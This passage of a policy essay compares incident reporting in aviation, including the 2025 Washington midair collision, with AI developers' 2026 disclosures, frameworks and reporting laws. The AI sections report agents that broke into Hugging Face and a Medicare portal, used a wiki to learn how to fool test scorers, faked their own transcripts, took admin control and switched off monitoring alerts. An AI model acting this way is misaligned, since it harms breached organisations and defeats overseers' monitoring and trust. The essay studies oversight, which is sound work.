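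Another approach, which Duflo and colleagues mention from the theoretical literature, is to change something at random and see whether the person responsible for monitoring reports it. A regulator could do this without harming patients by placing invented cases among the records that a hospital's safety staff review. It could also file test complaints with a ride-hailing company or place simulated incidents in an AI developer's logs. The share of test cases reported would directly estimate how complete the organization's reporting is, at least for incidents that resemble the test cases.

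## Confidential reporting in aviation

Near misses in aviation leave no wreckage and often no record unless the people involved describe them. Since 1976 the United States has encouraged pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report them through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary, confidential programme that protects most people who report from penalties. It had received more than two million reports by the end of 2023.

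Voluntary reports also described the danger near Washington's Reagan National Airport, where an airliner and an Army helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. Radar data showed it too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, had access to both but did not recognise the risk.

### What a mandate would miss

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, outside Washington, after its pilots and the controllers misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The crew told United, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

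A duty to report accidents would not have helped, because United had not had an accident. A mandate can cover near misses too, but the crew may be the only people who know about them, and they have good reason to keep quiet if the regulator can suspend their licences. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that protected reports are so useful because near misses are much more common than accidents, the crew survive to explain what happened, and they are usually willing to talk if they are guaranteed protection.

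Voluntary reports can also describe hazards that break no rule. In 2023 ASRS passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards, but said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. Mandatory reporting needs a threshold for what must be reported, and it is hard to write one that would cover markings that meet the standards but could still confuse pilots.

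### How a report is handled

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics, ground staff and drone crews can all report to ASRS. They send their reports to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which cannot fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA pays for most of the system, but NASA pays the system's director. NASA (2016) says this arrangement assures independence and confidentiality.

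NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff process each report. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read it within five working days. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, leaving out identifying details. They group reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis, which may include phoning the person who submitted the report.

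NASA then returns the top strip of the form, which shows the reporter's name and the date of receipt, and deletes its electronic copy of those details. It adds the analysed report to a public database, without anything that identifies the people involved, and destroys the original.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof of having filed. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

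- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it

A pilot's report doesn't reveal to the FAA who made the mistake, and it protects the pilot from the penalty if the FAA discovers the violation some other way. Under the incentive model from the first section, pilots therefore benefit from reporting even when the chance of discovery is tiny, and no fine for concealment is necessary.

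The exclusion for accidents and crimes stops people from using the system to escape punishment for the worst events. Operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. The aircraft's recorders and air traffic radar provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Many airlines also analyse recorder data from routine flights, which is called flight-data monitoring.

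| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory notification | A list of accidents and some serious incidents | Most near misses |
| Independent investigation | The causes of an accident, and who could have prevented it | Most events that end safely |
| Flight recorders and radar | How close aircraft came, and how often | What people saw, misheard or expected |
| Voluntary reports | What people saw, misheard or expected | How often such events happen |

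### Why report counts are not incident rates

Monthly reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) rose about 22-fold, from about 400 in its early days to 8,841 in 2023, without a matching rise in the danger of flying. The yearly total fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the industry, but that drop doesn't show that each flight was safer.

NASA warns against treating counts of reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as incident rates, because people choose whether to report. The total can rise because more people know about the system, filing online is easier, or more people want protection from a penalty. A pilot who fears an FAA investigation has more reason to file than one who only saw something worrying. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also states that NASA doesn't verify the reports.

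NASA also tried surveying pilots about safety incidents instead of waiting for them to submit reports. But a review found that the survey data should not be used to measure rates or trends either (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

After the Washington collision, investigators compared several kinds of report with flight-recorder and radar data for the same airport. The figures below come from the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), and cover encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters.

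| Source | Period | Events | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports through airlines | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Cockpit commands to climb, descend or level off, from flight recorders | 2021–2024 | 78 | about 20 |
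| Radar: within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | about 26 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,680 |

Pilots voluntarily reported more than twice as many close calls a year as controllers did under mandatory reporting. The two counts cover different periods and some reports may describe the same event, but this is good evidence that voluntary reports can add to mandatory ones. Controllers must report a suspected loss of separation. If a pilot had agreed to keep clear of a helicopter by sight, the controller might have seen nothing to report, even though the pilot was frightened.

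The voluntary reports also described problems that contributed to the 2025 accident. One pilot landing on runway 33 wrote that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing his aeroplane and then appeared to turn into its path. Controllers reported that handling helicopters and airliners at the same time was difficult. Radar can't supply this kind of detail or show whether the pilots were keeping apart by sight.

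Most aircraft that pass within a nautical mile of each other are in no immediate danger, and the pilots may be watching each other the whole time, so dividing the pilots' 85 reports by the 15,214 radar encounters would not measure how complete the reporting was. The 85 closest radar encounters are a more reasonable comparison, but the equal totals are a coincidence, and the NTSB did not match individual reports to radar tracks.

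Recorded data can mislead too. Airliners carry a system that issues commands to climb or descend if another aircraft gets dangerously close, but it suppresses them below 900 feet on descent to avoid false alarms. From 2020 to early 2025 the airport had 13.9 such commands per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. This lower rate made the airport look safer than average, but it could not reflect conflicts close to the runway, where the collision happened.

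### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet from Wichita was about to land on runway 33 as an Army Black Hawk flew down the Potomac River on a published helicopter route. The helicopter crew twice told the controller that they could see the jet and would stay clear of it. The aircraft collided 278 feet above the river. The route's altitude limit was 200 feet, but even a helicopter at that height over the riverbank would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach.

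In March 2025, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data behind the agency's count of 15,214 earlier encounters came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported. The final report describes the counts as based on radar. They came from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), an FAA-supported programme that combines radar data with voluntary reports and airlines' flight data, which may explain Homendy's description. The number is therefore not a count of warnings that pilots sent to the FAA, and it includes many encounters that were not near-collisions.

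The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. The first estimates investigators received conflicted with later ones, according to Price's (2026) presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

The NTSB found that the FAA had not used some of its radar data to track close encounters before the accident. From June 2022 to May 2025, one automated tool did flag 874 encounters near the airport for staff to review. Staff classified none as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. Staff focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and normally did not look for voluntary reports of the same events. FAA officials acknowledged at a hearing that the agency had missed the warning signs.

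After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group that included the airport's controllers also advised the FAA to move or remove the helicopter route. The FAA did neither. The group then asked it to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, and the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. Homendy (2026) testified to Congress, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that FAA rules required a yearly review of the chart but the agency could not document any.

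The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations in the probable cause, along with errors by the helicopter crew, the tower and the Army. More reports would probably not have fixed that failure, because somebody with the power to move the route still had to read the evidence and decide that the route was too dangerous.

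### Confidentiality and the public's claim to know

People will admit to misreading an instruction only if they believe the admission won't end their careers, and legal protection may not be enough to convince them. According to Price, the NTSB's findings about the FAA's air traffic organisation included fear of retaliation for raising safety issues. If publicity made people stop reporting, the loss would be hard to notice, because fewer reports could also mean fewer mistakes. Airlines might also stop sharing flight data if outsiders used it to rank them.

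Passengers bear the risk, and elected officials make decisions that affect it. In 2024 Congress approved ten more daily flights at Reagan National, apparently unaware of the FAA's data on near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025). Lawmakers might have approved the flights anyway, but they should have seen the data first.

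Confidentiality restricted even crash investigators' access to data. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB needs approval from the ASIAS board to obtain the programme's data, and again to publish them. It received only summaries of the voluntary reports by airline pilots and controllers. A software change, rather than confidentiality, led the FAA to stop adding to its public database of near midair collisions in 2021.

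The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a radar count doesn't expose anyone who filed a report. The FAA can protect a pilot's account of a mistake and still publish how often aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. California's confidentiality rule for ride-hailing hid companies' totals along with personal details. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define "close encounter" and publish a database of such encounters with their locations. Without a clear definition, a public figure like 15,214 could easily cause needless alarm.

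The NTSB also wants the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved in a close call. Helicopter operators near Washington were largely unaware that their flights were triggering alarms in airliners' cockpits, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

### Could a company use the same system?

One of the main things a pilot fears from the FAA is a suspended licence, which the FAA can promise not to impose. A company fears lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator doesn't control. To offer a company similar protection, the regulator would have to keep its incidents secret, and the public would know less about the organisation that profits from the risk. The FAA's conditions would also exclude many companies, because they require five years without a violation, which is unlikely for a large operator with thousands of incidents.

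Aviation regulators can safely forgive small mistakes partly because serious ones are hard to hide. Many people will notice an airliner crash, and the NTSB will then examine what everyone knew beforehand. By contrast, Uber may be the only organisation that knows of a passenger's complaint, and a hospital may be the only one able to recognise a complication as harm. If a regulator kept their reports secret and nobody investigated independently, outsiders would have little chance of discovering that the reports were incomplete or that the regulator had ignored them.

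Confidential reporting by a company's employees is easier to adapt to AI. In the airlines' voluntary programme, a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reviews employees' reports, and the airline can't use accepted reports to discipline the employees who filed them. Wei and Heim say the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and suggest that AI could have a similar system for learning from incidents and a separate one for accountability. Employees' reports could expose incidents that a company left out of its mandatory filings, but they are a poor substitute for those filings because employees don't have to report anything.

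Voluntary reporting may reveal little when an organisation monitors itself, as the Army's record near Washington shows. The Army encouraged its personnel to report near misses to a database that only the Army could see. The database received 24 reports from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them from the area around Reagan National. Yet military helicopters made 79% of the flights on helicopter routes near the airport in the 13 months to the end of January 2025. Radar showed that about half of all helicopter flights on the stretch of the route where the collision happened had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

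Army pilots may not have known they were too high, because their altimeters could be slightly wrong and the Army did not monitor flight data that might have revealed it. The NTSB recommended that the Army start monitoring flight data and survey its helicopter pilots to find out what stops them from reporting.

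## AI developers' voluntary frameworks and incident disclosures

AI developers do some of their riskiest work before they release a model, inside their own systems, where the public can't see what goes wrong. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The most serious case that OpenAI has identified is a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the public about it four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. In another case, OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach that officials might never have found, but only about 12 weeks after it happened.

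### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a voluntary safety framework, a policy on testing, safeguards and what the company will disclose. The companies name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and test new models for them. If a model crosses a set threshold for one of these capabilities, the company is supposed to add safeguards.

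Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports. It has sections on redacting those reports, choosing external reviewers and giving them access. External review can expose weak reasoning about a model's risks. But a reviewer who sees only a Risk Report can't find an incident that Anthropic overlooked, just as RALIANCE couldn't find assaults that nobody had reported to Uber.

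OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version limited the development and release of models based on their level of risk and set up an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for the company's risk assessments. A company can use incidents this way without promising to publish them, and OpenAI had no set procedure for publishing them until September 2026.

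Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds that the company calls critical capability levels. In the 2025 version, the company said it aimed to inform the authorities if a model reached one of these levels and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That aim concerns what a model can do, so it would not clearly apply to an agent that broke into a website during a test.

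The companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. Under the frameworks in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision at Anthropic, senior leaders made it at OpenAI, and internal councils made it at Google DeepMind. Outsiders could advise them but not overrule them.

The companies can also rewrite the frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) on 2 April. Version 3.4 was the fifth version in less than five months. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and Anthropic keeps a dated changelog, but anyone who wants to hold the company to a promise has to check which version applied at the time.

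### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

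Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest. Its main reason for dropping the pause was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead".

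If rivals are only a few months behind, a pause by one company may barely delay a dangerous model, and the company loses its influence over how others behave. Avin and colleagues saw the same collective action problem in the sharing of incident reports.

Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons not to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no AI developer's safety commitments are worth much. Anthropic did make the change openly and explain its reasons, which is better than leaving the pledge in place and ignoring it. Still, people who had relied on the pledge had no way to enforce it.

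Competition is a much weaker excuse for withholding incident reports than for not pausing training. A developer that pauses a training run for months could lose its lead, whereas telling another organisation that an agent has broken into its servers takes only an email. Disclosure may embarrass the developer, but it doesn't slow down its research.

A company can also pause training without having promised to. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August.

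### How the incidents came to light

Three of OpenAI's incidents have detailed timelines.

| | German programming wiki | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Over about two months, including June | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11–13 July |
| Who noticed first | Probably the wiki's moderators, by June | OpenAI, in a later review of old runs | Hugging Face |
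| When OpenAI knew | Weeks before the press report, according to unnamed employees | By 12 August | 20 July |
| When those affected heard from OpenAI | Unclear | 10 September | 20 July |
| When the public heard | Early September, from Reuters | Late September, from Australia's prime minister | 16 July from Hugging Face, then 21 July from OpenAI about its own role |
| Who checked the account | Outside researchers, who published their own | Services Australia, using its own logs | Hugging Face, a security firm working for OpenAI, and two research groups |

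Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI staff to some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

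The Medicare breach involved a public statistics portal for Australia's national health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got access to non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and texts released to Australia's parliament, OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs and had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

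Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learned that it was better to share partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An early notice would have let the agency start checking its own portal, even though wanting to be accurate is a fair reason to delay a full report. The agency took the portal offline within six days of hearing about the incident.

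The government also contributed to the public's wait. Services Australia's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. Information Age also quotes a text in which the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German site to swap tips on cheating in their tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a research group called the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI viewed the site. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

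OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* takes this argument seriously, because a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit the usual categories of harm.

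Other developers have had similar breaches. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked into an outside organisation during a security test, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, which explains how the model got out of the test but not why it then broke into the organisation's system.

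### Warnings that stopped inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

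A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. This time the responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and they shut it down. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

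OpenAI's tools and staff detected the events, but nobody with enough authority connected them. Injury reports get lost in much the same way when a supervisor hears about an accident but never logs it. A rule requiring OpenAI to publish every serious incident would have helped little, because its staff had not yet classed these events as serious.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI ran the test itself and had already used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring for that kind of behaviour.

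### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

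The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for known signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way could easily leave out behaviour that OpenAI hadn't recognised. OpenAI provided a much larger set after the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete.

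The investigators then tested how complete their set of transcripts was. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Few of the outside checks on companies in other industries have tested completeness so directly. But the messages and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, and agents also communicated in places that neither covered.

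The records also had a weakness that a factory's injury log doesn't have, because agents had tried to falsify the transcripts of their own actions. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out better fakes.

Their report gave the public a much clearer idea of the attack's scale. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The report also explained the motive differently. OpenAI named cheating by looking up solutions online as a primary motive, whereas METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's summary also mentions the scorer, so the accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers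 better would not have stopped agents that could already produce them.

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions the company had given the agents. METR filled part of this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly restricted agents to one intended method and warned that other approaches would fail.

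### What they could not check

OpenAI chose the period the review covered, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first warnings in May and the days up to 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's systems. The agreed scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it responded to the attack, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

The last exclusion mattered. When METR published its report on 26 August, OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach two weeks earlier, but the public did not know about the breach or the wiki. An investigator who was free to ask about similar incidents might have uncovered both.

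METR has said that a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. Its investigators interviewed staff and had access to most of the transcripts. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. They also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, so their work doesn't confirm that report's claims.

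The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. METR acknowledges that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model. The investigators had few alternatives in so little time, but it would have been useful to have a model from another developer read the material as well.

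OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators were free to describe the terms of their access, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

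This unusually candid admission describes a milder version of the problem with Gujarat's auditors, since METR needs OpenAI to invite it back but doesn't need its fee. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the company alone decides whether such groups get access. The security firm CrowdStrike also validated key findings, but it was helping OpenAI's lawyers.

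### Were the disclosures voluntary?

The Medicare case is the best evidence that voluntary disclosure works. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations, many of which may not have known that anything had happened.

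OpenAI has also published failures that affected nobody outside the company. In October it reported that agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system, and admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). Outsiders could not easily have discovered this. Commenting on an earlier disclosure of internal problems, thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model and for telling the public.

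OpenAI has also corrected its disclosures. In late July it added that agents had used four accounts on four other services, according to MyJoyOnline. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of reporting if the company dates and explains them. That seems right, because a company that expects criticism for every correction will delay publishing until it is certain.

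But outsiders kept disclosing information first. Hugging Face revealed the July attack and later published a 23-page technical account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to an earlier post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full report four weeks later. Two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one said the company had refused to answer. The other, Casar (2026), said on 2 September that OpenAI's 31 August reply was insufficient and complained that the company had not released its logs.

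A week later, on 9 September, Reuters reported that six sets of independent investigators had found agents using more than ten websites that OpenAI had not disclosed, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. OpenAI's email to Services Australia arrived at 2.42am on 10 September in Australia, which was still the morning of 9 September in San Francisco. The timing may be a coincidence, since OpenAI had begun its review weeks earlier. But as more people searched for its agents' traces, discovery became more likely and OpenAI had more to gain from reporting first.

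The timing of the three cases fits the second reading better. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of linking its agents to it, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach that nobody else had noticed, and it confirmed the wiki incident only after the press had reported it. It moved fastest when someone else already knew part of what had happened, though three cases can't prove a rule and the Hugging Face attack was also the most urgent.

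The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an account of incidents in its own tests within about ten days. OpenAI took about three times as long to tell Australia about a breach, even though it had already documented the breach. Unlike OpenAI, the institute has no customers or investors to lose, and its investigation may have been simpler.

### The promises of September

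On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on disclosing misalignment, which is AI behaviour that a system's developers or users did not intend. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. This could help prevent failures like the one in May and June, when warnings did not reach the right people.

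The policy gives OpenAI six business days to publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and 12 to publish those that need a minor investigation, according to an Australian official's email quoted by Information Age. These deadlines are short, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, the deadline runs from when the company receives notice of a crash, whether or not it has verified the facts. It would be harder for OpenAI to delay disclosure if its deadlines ran from when it first recorded an incident.

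OpenAI has continued to disclose incidents since then, including the internal incident in October. Kwon also told the Australian hearing that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing agents' activity back to November 2025. When an affected organisation publishes its own dates, as Australia did, outsiders can check whether OpenAI notified it immediately.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to having outside experts, called embedded evaluators, work inside it. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can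 enforce it in court. It is not yet clear how much of these commitments the companies have carried out.

Embedded evaluators could fix some of the weaknesses of METR's review. Someone who worked at OpenAI all year could have followed up the warnings in May, and would not have had to understand more than a thousand long transcripts in six days. But their value to the public will depend on who chooses them, whether the company can dismiss them, and what they can publish without its permission. If OpenAI could still redact anything that wasn't already public, an embedded evaluator could learn of another breach like the Medicare one and be unable to tell anyone in Australia.

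## Incident-reporting and audit laws for AI developers

OpenAI probably had no duty under California law to report the Medicare breach to the state, and it is doubtful whether it had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But most kinds of incident meet the law's definition only if someone dies or is injured or the damage is enormous, and there is no sign that either incident caused such harm.

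New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline from 1 January 2027. The EU's existing reporting duty covers serious cyberattacks, and a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover some incidents that harm nobody.

### The duties compared

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It followed a much stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

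The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

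| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 under the Act's timetable | Bill before the House |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
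| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | State office | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Department of Commerce |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline in the governor's summary | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
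| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |
| What is published | Safety frameworks, reports on new models and, from 2027, a yearly incident summary | Safety frameworks and reports on models | No routine publication of incident reports | As in California, plus redacted audit reports |
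| Who verifies | No required audit | No required audit | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | A yearly auditor, and a licensed verifier for the largest developers |

California's SB 53 gives all developers of frontier models the same duty to report safety incidents, but only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, can be fined for failing to report.

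The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that took a month to decide could therefore file later than California's 15 days would allow. The FRONTIER Act's wording is harder to exploit because the reporting period starts when the company knows the relevant facts, however it has classified them.

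The public doesn't yet know how many reports developers have filed under SB 53. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor yearly summaries with anonymised totals. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests. As of December 2026, no fine under SB 53 or the EU rules for these models appears to have become public.

There has been at least one public accusation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. The accusation is untested. Outsiders could make it because the assessments were supposed to appear on the company's website. They could not have detected a missing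 incident report, because those reports go confidentially to the state government.

### California's definition of a critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
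- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

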